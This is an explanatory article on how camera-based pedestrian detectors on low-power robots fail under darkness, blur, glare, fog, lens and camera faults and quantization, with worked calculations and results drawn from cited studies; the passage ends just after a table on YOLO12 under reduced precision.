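# Safety of camera-based object detection on low-power robots: how it fails, how failure is noticed, and how the robot responds

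## Object detection on a small robot, from camera frame to brake

An object detector is a neural network that finds and classifies the objects in an image. It returns a set of rectangular boxes, each with a class (such as "person" or "bicycle") and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Many small robots that move among people rely on an object detector because cameras are cheap and light and use little power. The safety of these robots depends on what happens between the camera capturing an image and the wheels stopping, and especially on what happens when a person is in front of the robot and the detector returns no box.

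The robots vary in size and use. Sidewalk delivery robots carry meals and parcels. Service robots work mostly indoors; NVIDIA (2026), which makes chips and small computers for robots, lists Matic's home-cleaning robots among the first adopters of its next board. Research rovers are smaller still. Students working with Duckietown, a teaching platform with toy-sized robot cars, ran a detector on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap hobbyist computer, with a Google Coral accelerator, a plug-in device for neural-network arithmetic. *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) describes a rover about 15 cm long, with a camera 20 cm above the ground, that follows a strip of black tape through a warehouse at 0.3 to 0.8 metres per second.

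Each of these machines carries an embedded computer, a small computer with tight limits on power, memory and cooling. The warehouse rover has a Jetson Nano, which NVIDIA rates at 5 to 10 watts. NVIDIA's current developer kits for students and researchers start a little above that and go much higher.

| Computer | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 4 GB | 5–10 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 7–25 W |
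| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 15–60 W |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 40–130 W |

The Jetson Orin Nano 2, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026 and expects to sell in the first half of 2027, still has 8 GB of memory. NVIDIA claims it runs neural networks twice as fast as the Orin Nano Super, or matches its performance with 40% less power in the 15-watt mode. Mendoza (2026) puts its maximum power at 40 watts in *Upcoming Jetson Orin Nano 2 boosts edge AI performance to 78 TOPS*. Pasandideh and colleagues ran a compact detector, YOLOv11s, on the older Jetson Nano and measured a total power draw of about 5.2 watts and memory use of about 2.7 GB out of 4 GB. A second network to check the detector would have to fit in the remaining memory.

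### One frame, step by step

Each pixel of the camera's sensor collects light during the exposure. If the exposure is too short in dim surroundings, the image is noisy, and if it is too long, a walking person is blurred. An image processor then turns the raw pixel values into a colour picture by filling in colours, suppressing noise and adjusting brightness, which may erase the faint contrast between a dark coat and a dark wall. Next, software shrinks the picture to the size the network expects, which may reduce a distant person to a few pixels. The warehouse rover's camera, for example, delivers 1280 × 720 pixels, but its networks were trained on images of 256 × 256.

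The network usually belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. YOLO predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, while earlier detectors first proposed regions of the image and then classified each one. The single pass suits a robot that must react quickly. YOLO typically fails by giving a low score to a person who looks unlike the people in its training images. To fit a network onto a small computer, developers often store its numbers with fewer bits (quantization), which can also change the scores.

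A filter then discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it discards a box around a real pedestrian if the score is 0.48. Boxes with a score of 0.7 are not necessarily correct 70% of the time, even though the score looks like a probability.

Conventional YOLO networks produce many overlapping boxes around each object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. When two people walk side by side, it can delete the box around one of them. Some newer networks avoid this step. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) describes the latest generation, YOLO27, whose larger models produce one box per object directly and whose compact models can run with or without suppression.

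A tracker links boxes from successive frames into paths and estimates where each person is heading. Many trackers accept a new path only after several detections in a row, so they may never track a person whom the detector finds only in every third frame. Finally, the planner compares people's paths with the robot's own and issues a motion command to slow, steer or brake. The frame used for that command is already old, and this delay lengthens the distance the robot needs to stop.

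Some research robots do not connect the detector to the brakes. Pasandideh and colleagues deliberately kept the warehouse rover's detector separate from its motors so that they could feed the detector bad images without crashing the rover. A simple colour filter finds the tape, and an ultrasonic range sensor stops the wheels when something comes within 4 cm, a distance the rover covers in a twentieth of a second at top speed. They therefore tested the detector and the board, but not whether a robot that braked based on the detector's boxes would have stopped in time.

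### How to count right and wrong boxes

To score a detector, someone first draws the true boxes by hand. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true one enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction is correct under the common requirement of 0.5, but under a requirement of 0.75 it counts as two errors, a false alarm (a box with no matching person) and a miss (a person with no matching box).

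Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If five pedestrians are in view and the detector returns five boxes, four around different pedestrians and one around a litter bin, precision and recall are both 80%.

precision = 4 correct boxes / 5 boxes = 0.8

recall = 4 people found / 5 people = 0.8

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold tends to find more people but also to mistake more litter bins for people. Average precision removes this dependence by covering all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as boxes are admitted one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. If the litter bin has the lowest score of the five, precision stays at 1 until the curve ends at a recall of 0.8, so the area is 0.8. If the litter bin has the highest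 score, the area drops to 0.64, because the usual convention gives each level of recall the best precision available at that level or beyond, which here is 0.8 throughout. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this area over all classes of object. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, mAP also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

This calculation gives the same result whether the one pedestrian missed out of five stood thirty metres away across the road or one metre in front of the wheels. In a test set of 1,000 pedestrians of whom 20 are within two metres of the camera, a detector that finds everybody except those 20 has a recall of 98%. Averaging over classes makes failures to detect people even less visible in the score. If average precision for people fell from 80 to 40 points and the other 79 COCO classes stayed the same, mAP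 would fall by half a point. Sapkota and Karkee report preliminary COCO scores from 42.3 for the smallest YOLO27 model to 60.4 for the largest at the same image size. These scores are a fair guide to which network is better in general, but they don't measure how well either detects a person at close range.

A robot also runs at a single confidence threshold, whereas mAP averages over all of them. Precision and recall can differ widely at one threshold, as Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center show in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*. They trained a YOLO detector only on pedestrians, using images from full-size cars, and counted hits at an IoU of 0.5. With the confidence threshold fixed at 0.7, precision averaged 0.996 per frame and recall 0.428. Almost every box held a person, so anyone who looked only at the boxes would have judged the detector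 nearly perfect, but more than half of the people in an average frame had no box. A production detector would probably do better, because the threshold is strict and the team trained without the usual artificial variation of images.

### How large a person appears

The size of a person in the image follows from a simple rule for a camera that looks straight ahead:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

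The focal length in pixels measures how strongly a lens magnifies. The warehouse rover's webcam has a diagonal field of view of 55 degrees, which at 1280 × 720 pixels gives a focal length of about 1,410 pixels. The rover's camera points down at 45 degrees, but this example assumes the same camera is mounted level on a delivery robot. An adult 1.7 metres tall, standing 10 metres away, is then 240 pixels tall in the image. Shrinking the frame fivefold to fit a network input 256 pixels wide reduces this to 48 pixels. At 20 metres, the adult is 24 pixels tall in the shrunken frame and a child one metre tall is 14. A given position error also lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. A sideways error of 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.9 for a box 100 pixels wide, but 0.33 for a box 10 pixels wide, which counts as a miss.

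Close to the robot, a person is too large to fit in the frame. At one metre the same adult would be 2,400 pixels tall, over three times the height of the frame, so the camera captures only a strip of the body half a metre high. On a low robot, that strip is mostly legs. A network trained on pictures of whole pedestrians may give it a low score, even though a miss matters most at this distance.

### Why a miss is silent

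A second sensor can check a false box because the box has a position. If a range finder pointing the same way measures free space, the robot can ignore the box and drive on. A missed object produces no box, so the second sensor has no position to check, which is why Kees and colleagues call such errors silent. A range sensor that watches the whole path can still stop the robot for an obstacle the camera missed, as the ultrasonic sensor on the warehouse rover does, but it is then acting as another detector, with its own blind spots.

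Tracking helps a little when the detector misses someone. If a person had a box in the last ten frames and suddenly has none, the gap suggests a missed detection, and the tracker can continue the person's path for a while. Tracking cannot help with someone who never had a box. The robot's log does not reveal these misses either. It records braking for a shadow, but when the robot passes an undetected child at arm's length, the entry is the same as for an empty pavement. Only a person who goes through the recording and marks the people by hand will find the miss.

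Kees and colleagues generally treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. In a car, needless braking risks a rear-end collision in which bodywork protects the occupants, while a miss can mean hitting an unprotected pedestrian. They call this a simplification and point out that a detector that reported a pedestrian in every unreadable image would keep the vehicle from ever setting off.

### Degraded input, compromised systems and the response to a fault

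A detector can miss an object because its input is degraded or because the system is compromised. Degraded input is an image spoiled by darkness, noise, blur, weather, dirt or a camera fault. In a compromised system, a hardware error or an attacker has corrupted the scene, the sensor, the computation or its timing. The distinction matters because image checks can measure darkness but can't reveal a flipped bit in the network's memory, which leaves the image unchanged. An attacker's printed pattern can also appear in a sharp, well-lit image. The two categories can overlap. Mud on the lens is degraded input, but it is also an attack if a vandal put it there, and the robot needs the same remedy in either case.

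Engineers describe a robot's response to a fault as fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational, but for a long time they used these terms inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how the terms were used for cars and bases its definitions on a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Suppose a robot's camera freezes. The robot is fail-safe if it gives up its task and enters a well-defined condition that maintains a safe state, for instance by braking and standing still. It is fail-degraded if it continues the task in a safe state with less than its nominal performance. The standard example from cars is limp-home mode, in which a car with a faulty engine completes the trip at reduced speed. The robot is fail-operational if it continues in a safe state with at least nominal performance,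 for instance by switching to an identical second camera. It is fail-unsafe if it cannot maintain a safe state.

Under these definitions, a label applies to a system only for a particular combination of faults. A robot can be fail-operational when one camera dies and fail-unsafe when two do, and one combination that the designers overlooked is enough to invalidate a label for the whole robot. The label can also differ between a component and the system that contains it. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two motors, one of which goes limp after a fault. That motor is fail-safe. The steering system is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full required force, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to steer safely.

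The definitions assume that the designers have already accounted for the technology's limits. Dusk is one of them, because the image is too dark even though the camera and computer work as designed. Kees and colleagues nevertheless count the bad image as the fault, and call their detector fail-degraded because it lowers its confidence threshold as image quality drops. This is a reasonable extension of the term, but it doesn't show that the robot is in a safe state, since a detector that finds more people in the dark with a lower threshold may still miss too many. A stopped robot isn't necessarily in a safe state either. Stolte and colleagues insist that one can judge a safe state only together with the surrounding traffic, and stopping may be harmless in a corridor but dangerous halfway across a road.

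## How poor images cause missed people

A detector recognises a person from differences between neighbouring pixels. The first layers of the network respond to edges, later layers combine edges into limbs and outlines, and the last layers convert the strength of the combined response into a confidence score. Training images contain far more background than people, so the network learns to score most locations close to zero unless the response is strong. A poor image weakens the response, and the detector misses a person when the score falls below the confidence threshold or the network proposes no box at all.

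Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, listed 26 ways in which a vehicle's camera can fail, covering the lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image processor. They could not rank the failures by risk because they had no reference data for the ratings. They wrote software that imitates the failures with a clear effect on the picture, in 130 settings, and ran six detectors on about 500 altered street images from Karlsruhe. Their results show which faults disturb a detector most, but they scored only cars, at an IoU of 0.7. The losses may well be larger for people, who are smaller and change shape as they walk.

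### Darkness

Photons reach a pixel at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the count varies with a standard deviation of √N, which gives

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 400 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20. With a quarter of the light, it collects 100 photons and the ratio halves to 10.

Suppose a pixel imaging a wall collects 400 photons and a pixel imaging a slightly darker coat collects 360. The difference of 40 is twice the noise of about 20. In a quarter of the light, the difference and the noise are both about 10. At 4.5% of the light, the pixels collect about 18 and 16 photons, and the difference is less than half the noise. The sensor's electronics add more noise, which doesn't shrink with the light. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the noise equally. Quantization can also add errors inside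 the network.

Averaging over n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n, and a network does something similar when it combines many small responses. This helps less with small people. A child one metre tall with the same proportions as a 1.7-metre adult covers about a third as many pixels at the same distance, so the noise left after averaging over the whole body is 1.7 times as high for the child.

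In the preprint *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), both at a high school, measured how quickly detectors fail as the light drops. They took daylight drone pictures of people pretending to be lost or injured, reduced the light, added photon and sensor noise and a blue tint, and ran three detectors with quite different designs. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed. The table gives recall.

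| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| 33% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| 13% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row corresponds to dim dusk, not night. Mean average precision, which covers all thresholds, also fell to 0.001 or less in that row, so the detector would still have missed the people at a lower threshold.

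These pictures are darker than those a real camera would take at dusk, because a camera would lengthen the exposure and amplify the signal. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not separate the effects of darkness, noise and tint, but they did find that part of the problem lies in the network. On a second set of drone pictures, at 33% of the light, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people and RT-DETR found none. Further training on moderately darkened pictures raised YOLOv11's recall at the darkest level from zero to 19%. But on 300 real night pictures taken by drones over cities, it raised the number of people found only from 2 to 4 out of 759. Some of that failure comes from the change of scene, since the network was trained on pictures of staged rescues.

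Results on real night images from street level are less extreme but still poor. Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026), in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, drove a car with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera on its roof around Helsinki and Espoo for 60 hours in low light. YOLOv11l, a larger relative of the warehouse rover's detector, found 15.4% of the 1,173 pedestrians in their test images. They had chosen the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, so an overly strict threshold does not explain the result. Training the same network on 51,483 ordinary images, labelled automatically using the thermal camera, raised recall to 20.8%. Many of the pedestrians were far from the car, so a slow robot that needs to see people only within a few metres should do better, but Bouzoulas and colleagues report no results by distance or for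 children.

Detectors miss people at night partly because of their training data. *NightSteps* (2026) reports that JAAD, a collection of clips for predicting whether pedestrians will cross, has 3 night clips out of 347, and that the similar PIE collection has none. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes three collections for pedestrian detection that include night images: NightOwls; EuroCity Persons, which covers day and night in 31 European cities; and LLVIP, which comes from raised surveillance cameras. A network trained on LLVIP learns from many images of people in the dark, but these are taken from above, while a sidewalk robot's camera is at about knee height.

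### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, the image of a moving person slides across the sensor. For someone who crosses in front of the camera,

smear in pixels = focal length in pixels × speed × exposure time / distance

A camera with 640 pixels across and a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees has a focal length of 554 pixels. If a person walks past at 1.5 metres per second, two metres away, and the exposure lasts 1/30 of a second, the smear is

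554 × 1.5 × (1/30) / 2 ≈ 14 pixels

A torso half a metre wide covers about 139 pixels at this distance, so it blurs only at its edges. A lower leg 12 cm wide covers only 33 pixels. The feet blur more because each foot stands still for more than half of every stride and must then swing forward at more than twice walking speed, which smears it over at least 28 pixels. An object narrower than its own smear also fades into the background, so a walking stick 7 pixels wide that smears over 14 pixels keeps half its contrast. This blurring of legs and other narrow objects matters for a low robot because it sees mostly legs at close range.

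The robot's own turning also blurs the image, and it blurs distant objects as much as near ones. A turn of 60 degrees per second smears everything near the centre of this image by about 19 pixels during the same exposure. An exposure of 1/120 of a second would reduce the walker's smear to 3.5 pixels, but it would also collect a quarter of the light and halve the signal-to-noise ratio. In a dim corridor, only adding light would allow a shorter exposure without more noise.

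The effect of a smear depends on the size of the person in the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their blur with the size of the picture, which gave a smear of 16 pixels in one set of drone images and 100 in the other. Most people in both sets had boxes equivalent to squares between 32 and 96 pixels wide. The 16-pixel smear reduced recall from almost 90% to between 33% and 48%, and the 100-pixel smear reduced it to almost zero. The walker in the example is about 470 pixels tall, so a 14-pixel smear would do far less harm, but it could be enough to make the detector miss a smaller figure.

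Blur also affects a network before it makes objects hard for a person to see. At one blur setting that Ceccarelli and Secci tried, the vehicles were still easy to see, but none of the six detectors had an average precision above 60%. Three of them had scored between 87% and 89% on clean images.

### Overexposure, underexposure and glare

Each pixel can record only so much light. When two neighbouring pixels both reach the maximum, the image shows the same white for both, and later processing cannot restore the edge between a pale shirt and a sunlit window. If the camera shortens the exposure to preserve the window, the person in front of it turns nearly black, and only a handful of brightness levels represent the whole body. Automatic exposure based on the picture's average brightness can easily cause this, because the window is large and the person is small. Such light is common indoors.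 In the warehouse where Pasandideh and colleagues recorded their images, the sun glared through the west-facing windows between 14:00 and 16:00.

Ceccarelli and Secci tested six detectors at ten brightness settings, and large changes in either direction sharply reduced the performance of all six. Two of the detectors use a pair of cameras, and these failed even when only one camera's image was too bright or too dark, so a second camera is a backup only if the software can work without the first. Flare, the row of coloured spots that the sun produces inside a lens, affected the two-camera detectors less, lowering their performance by at most 13 points. The single-camera detectors lost between 27 points (from 87% to 60%) and 32 points (from 89% to 57%).

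Glare can hide people and also cause false alarms. In the drone images, strong sun glint like that seen on floodwater lowered the recall of Faster R-CNN from 88% to 63% and raised its false alarms from 33 to 655. In such glare, a robot with this detector would brake for reflections and miss more than a third of the people.

### Fog, rain and a dirty lens

Fog removes light that comes from the scene and adds grey light of its own. The usual model is

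observed brightness = scene brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t)

where t is the share of light that gets through. The contrast between a person and the wall behind shrinks to the fraction t, which falls exponentially with distance. In fog so thick that 5% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, 30% remains at 20 metres but 89% at two metres. Fog should therefore trouble a slow robot, which has to detect people a few metres ahead, much less than a car. Condensation on the lens gives no such relief, because it lowers the contrast of near and distant people alike.

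Recall depends on more than contrast. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust hazes with nearly the same overall contrast. At the highest haze level, YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. The dust had a brown tint, a different texture and coarse grain, but they did not test which of these caused the difference in recall. A robot that measures only image contrast could not tell these two cases apart.

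Falling rain streaks the image and partly obscures the scene. Its effect on YOLOv11 differed so much between smaller and larger drone images that either result alone would be misleading. In the smaller images, even heavy rain lowered recall by less than four points. In the larger ones, where the streaks were much longer relative to the people, the model found only 6% of the people.

Unlike falling rain, drops and dirt on the lens stay in the same place in the image. A drop bends the light and blurs part of the image, while mud blocks the view. When a robot and a pedestrian are on course to collide, each moving in a straight line at constant speed, the pedestrian also stays in the same place in the image and only grows larger. A patch of mud in that place can hide the pedestrian for most of the approach, whereas a pedestrian who was not on course to collide would move across the image and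 out from behind the mud.

An average over many pictures hides this danger. Ceccarelli and Secci laid photographs of dirt, scratches, raindrops, condensation and ice over the street images. Most of the dirt and scratches changed average precision by less than 5%, while ice and condensation that covered much of the view reduced it severely. The effect depended heavily on which photograph they used. An operator cannot use these results to decide how much mud is acceptable, and they come from overlays rather than lenses that got dirty outdoors. Dirt on the outside of a lens is easy to remove, but removing dust from the inside may require a specialist.

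### Faults inside the camera

How odd an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it impairs detection. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, banding (faint parallel lines across the image) and up to 500 dead pixels lowered average precision by at most four points. Removing the colour, which hardly hinders a human viewer, reduced it to below 10% for most of the detectors. None of these detectors had been trained on images with altered colours, and they had evidently come to depend on colour. Developers could have reduced that dependence by varying the colours during training.

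Ceccarelli and Secci also applied such faults to the images of a simulated car that steered by a single camera through a town with 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They ran 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults. The car had 4 collisions when the images were clean, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. Black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results, although most of the detectors had tolerated scratches. Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads the car even completed some trips with a black image because nothing stood in its way, so a trip without a collision is weak evidence that the camera works.

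### Faulty images from an image generator

Most of these tests apply a fixed filter to a good image. The practice began with ImageNet-C, a set of degraded images for testing image classifiers, and Michaelis and colleagues brought it to object detection for driving in 2019. Fixed filters are repeatable, and because they don't move anything in the image, the hand-drawn boxes around objects remain correct. However, they can only reproduce effects that someone has written down as a formula, and the tests usually apply one effect at a time.

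In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) tried to get more variety by using generative models. They started with 796 images recorded by a JetBot, a small robot built around the Jetson Nano. A language model generated about 10,000 descriptions of faults, such as rain on the lens or a dark tunnel, each with a suggested strength for the change to the image. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, then redrew the recorded images to fit the descriptions, and a third model filtered out poor matches. The resulting collection, VisionFault, contains 350,751 images.

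Pasandideh and Rettberg tested it on a lane-following network, which predicts the position of the lane's centre and does not detect objects. In the fog scenario with the worst result, 31% of the predictions fell within 0.10 of the true position, in normalised image coordinates, compared with 44.5% in the mildest fog. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the fog reduced accuracy, because they give no matching percentage for clean images and say only that most predictions were within 0.10. The scenario with the worst result is also labelled "slight" fog.

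The reported typical error (the root mean square) also rose by 99%, from 0.105 to 0.209, while R², the share of the variation in position that the network explains, fell only from about 0.85 to 0.755. These results cannot both hold for the same set of positions, because doubling the error would quadruple the unexplained share, from 0.15 to about 0.6, and lower R² to about 0.4. The clean and faulty images probably differed in more than the faults, so the 99% is not a reliable measure of the effect of fog.

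Pasandideh and colleagues later ran three YOLO detectors on VisionFault images, mainly to measure the computer's power, heat and speed. The detectors kept between 89% and 92% of the baseline detections on average, and about 70% in the worst scenario. These figures are weak evidence about pedestrians, even though they look better than the drone results, because they combine people with animals, cars and traffic signs. The rover's camera also points down too steeply to see anything above its own height of 20 cm, so the "people" in these images can be little more than feet or toy figures.

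The labels on generated images may also be wrong. To add fog, Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed version of the picture and reconstructs it under the guidance of the text. The more noise it adds, the less of the original picture it preserves. It may shift the tape on the floor or replace a distant person with plausible fog. If the person is gone but still listed in the label, the test counts a detector's correct answer as a miss. The filter that compares the image with its description does not catch this, because a picture of dense fog with nobody in it still matches the words "dense fog". Someone would have to check a sample by hand, particularly among the most heavily altered images. Pasandideh and Rettberg plan to compare their scenarios with randomly generated ones, which would show whether the language model improves the scenarios but would not test the labels.

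### Adding light

The simplest remedy for darkness is a flashlight. Ma, Zhong and Shi (2025), in *ICanC*, put one on an indoor robot with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. The camera's detector found 100% of pedestrians by day, 25% at night and 100% at night with the flashlight on. They don't give the number of trials, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. There is little doubt that the flashlight helped, since it provides the light that the camera needs.

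ICanC switches the lamp on only when the lidar detects something that is approaching and could reach the robot within about three seconds. This takes about 30 milliseconds and saves energy, but the camera goes without the lamp if the system misreads the lidar data. In tests with recorded scenes, the system recognised 73% of the dangerous ones. The published scores would fit 11 dangerous scenes, with the lamp staying off in three. Ma and colleagues had car headlights in mind, which draw up to 65 watts. Their flashlight draws 1.5 watts, so a small robot could leave it on all night and avoid such errors.

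A lamp on the robot has a short reach, because a person twice as far away receives a quarter of the light. It doesn't fix a dirty lens, and in fog it also lights up the droplets in front of the camera. A thermal camera detects body heat and needs no lamp, but it costs more and doesn't work through ordinary glass, so Bouzoulas and colleagues had to mount theirs outside the car.

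## What shrinking a detector for a small computer costs

A large detector is usually too slow for a small robot. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the smallest YOLO models process more than six images per second, but the medium-sized YOLO26m processes only about one, according to *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026). Developers can reduce the computation by choosing a network with fewer parameters (the numbers it learns in training), giving it smaller images, or storing its numbers with fewer bits. Any of these can make the detector miss people it would otherwise find.

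### Fewer parameters

Most YOLO generations come in several sizes, which share a design but differ in the number and width of their layers. The smaller ones are faster but less accurate. Developers can also shrink a network by pruning it, which means removing the parameters that contribute least and training the rest a little longer.

*Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) reports that a small YOLO detector for KITTI, a collection of street images, gained 0.6% in mAP after losing 65% of its parameters. On COCO, less could be pruned before accuracy fell, likely because KITTI has far fewer classes and so needs fewer parameters. A robot that needs to recognise only people, bicycles and cars may be able to use a similarly pruned detector, but these scores don't measure accuracy on dark or blurred images.

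Pruning doesn't always make a detector faster. In *Design and Implementation of a Lightweight Object Detection System* (2025), pruning a detector for people and vehicles lowered its accuracy without making it significantly faster. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) found that running time on a Jetson AGX Orin did not follow the number of arithmetic operations. One network with fewer operations than YOLOv5n was only 7% faster in 16-bit arithmetic. A computer also spends time moving data, and pruning may barely reduce that time.

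### Smaller images

Halving the width and height of the input leaves a quarter of the pixels and roughly a quarter of the arithmetic. The cost is that people shrink too. With a vertical field of view of 60 degrees, the focal length is 554 pixels for an input 640 pixels tall and 222 pixels for an input 256 pixels tall. A child 1.1 metres tall, standing 10 metres away, then has a height of

554 × 1.1 / 10 ≈ 61 pixels in the 640-pixel image

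222 × 1.1 / 10 ≈ 24 pixels in the 256-pixel image

Processing the smaller image takes about a sixth of the arithmetic. But the child in it is now about as small as a one-metre child 50 metres in front of a car appears in images from one of the thermal cameras in *Descriptor* (2026), where that child is 23 pixels tall. *Descriptor*, which describes an infrared road dataset, treats 50 metres as the most demanding distance for a car's automatic emergency braking.

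*Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) reports that reducing the input size from 640 to 320 pixels lowered recall from 0.416 to 0.313 and mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.459 to 0.303. The detector missed more than half of the road users even at 640 pixels, so either it was weak or the test was hard. A better detector might lose less accuracy at the smaller size.

The height at which detection starts to fail varies between detectors. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) found that the accuracy of older detectors was fairly stable until people shrank to about 40 to 60 pixels tall. The decline starts at a smaller height for a network trained on small figures. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a tiny person detector for drones that also uses motion between frames. It detected 80% of people between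 32 and 72 pixels tall, 73% of those between 20 and 32, and 59% of those between 12 and 20. These figures come from tests on computer-generated people pasted into real drone footage, and they use a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25.

At two metres, the same child is 122 pixels tall even in the 256-pixel image. A robot slow enough to need detection only within a few metres may therefore lose little by shrinking its images. If it needs to detect things farther away, its developers can feed the network an unshrunk crop from the middle of the frame, but then the network can't detect people stepping in from the sides.

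### Fewer bits

A trained network normally stores each number in 32 bits. Quantization replaces these numbers with integers, most often of 8 bits. The formula in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) is

q = round(x / s) + z

where x is the original number, q is the integer, s is the step between neighbouring values that the integers can represent, and z is the integer that stands for zero. To recover an approximate value, the computer calculates s × (q − z).

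Suppose the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, lie between −6 and 6. Eight bits give the integers from 0 to 255, with 255 steps between them, so s = 12 / 255 ≈ 0.047, and z is 128. For an activation of 1,

q = round(1 / 0.047) + 128 = 149

which converts back to 0.99. Rounding shifts an activation by at most half a step, or 0.024, but this is enough to turn an activation of 0.02 into exactly zero. An activation of 9 would need the integer 319, which doesn't exist. The computer uses 255 instead, and the next layer receives a value just under 6. A range from −12 to 12 would preserve the 9 but double the step, and with it the largest rounding error. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes this trade-off between clipping large values and rounding small ones.

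Developers usually choose the activation ranges before the robot drives. In this method, called static range setting, they run typical images through the network, record each layer's activations and fix a range for that layer. Dynamic range setting computes new ranges for every image. It often gives higher accuracy, but *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) explains that most practitioners use static ranges because dynamic ones take too much computation.

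A static range fits the images that the developers used to set it. A noisy image can contain larger differences between neighbouring pixels than any of those images, and the network then clips the resulting activations. Fog or darkness can instead shrink the activations, so fewer steps cover them and rounding erases more of the difference between a person and the background. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) found that corrupted images moved the activations of 6-bit image classifiers away from the statistics of the range-setting images. On these corrupted images, the quantized classifiers were markedly more fragile than the full-precision ones.

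### Range errors that make people vanish

A badly chosen range can also make a detector much less accurate on good images. Jafari and colleagues first set the ranges of their drone detector with a moving average over batches of images, a common default that smooths out rare large values. In their network, those values describe large boxes, which belong to people close to the camera. The quantized network made these boxes too small, an error that on a sidewalk robot would affect the people closest to the robot. Average precision fell to 0.361, compared with 0.702 at 32 bits. When they used the true minimum and maximum instead, the same network scored 0.694. Using more images with the moving average didn't help, and in a related network it lowered average precision from 0.274 to 0.228.

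In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran YOLO26n on a Raspberry Pi 4 to measure cucumbers. After they quantized the whole network to INT8, it returned no detections on any image. YOLO26 puts box coordinates, which run from 0 to 640, and confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1, into one block of numbers, and the software used a single step size of 7.71 for both. The highest score, 0.85, was about a ninth of a step, so it rounded to zero. A better choice of range would not have helped, because the smallest step that covers 640 pixels with 8 bits is 640 / 255 ≈ 2.5. Even a perfect score of 1 is less than half of that, so it would also round to zero.

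Kaur and colleagues fixed this by keeping the last part of the network, which produces the boxes, at 32 bits. The detector then found the cucumber in every image again. They expect the same failure in other detectors that produce one box per object directly and share this output layout. A developer who looks at a few test images will notice the failure immediately, but one who checks only speed and memory could miss it and choose the failed version, because it was the fastest detector the team ran on that board.

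### YOLO12 on clean and noisy images

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested reduced precision and poor images together. They ran five sizes of YOLO12 in four number formats: 32-bit floating point (FP32), 16-bit floating point (FP16), 8-bit integers (INT8) with static ranges, and INT8 with dynamic ranges. They degraded COCO's validation images with noise, blur, low contrast or heavy JPEG compression. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1. The values for noisy images are calculated from the clean scores and the percentages lost under medium noise.

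| YOLO12 size | Clean, FP32 | Clean, INT8 | Noisy, FP32 | Noisy, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 | 0.333 | 0.165 | 0.131 |
| Small | 0.476 | 0.411 | 0.252 | 0.215 |
| Medium | 0.523 | 0.485 | 0.357 | 0.310 |
| Large | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.376 | 0.356 |
| Extra-large | 0.551 | 0.520 | 0.401 | 0.340 |

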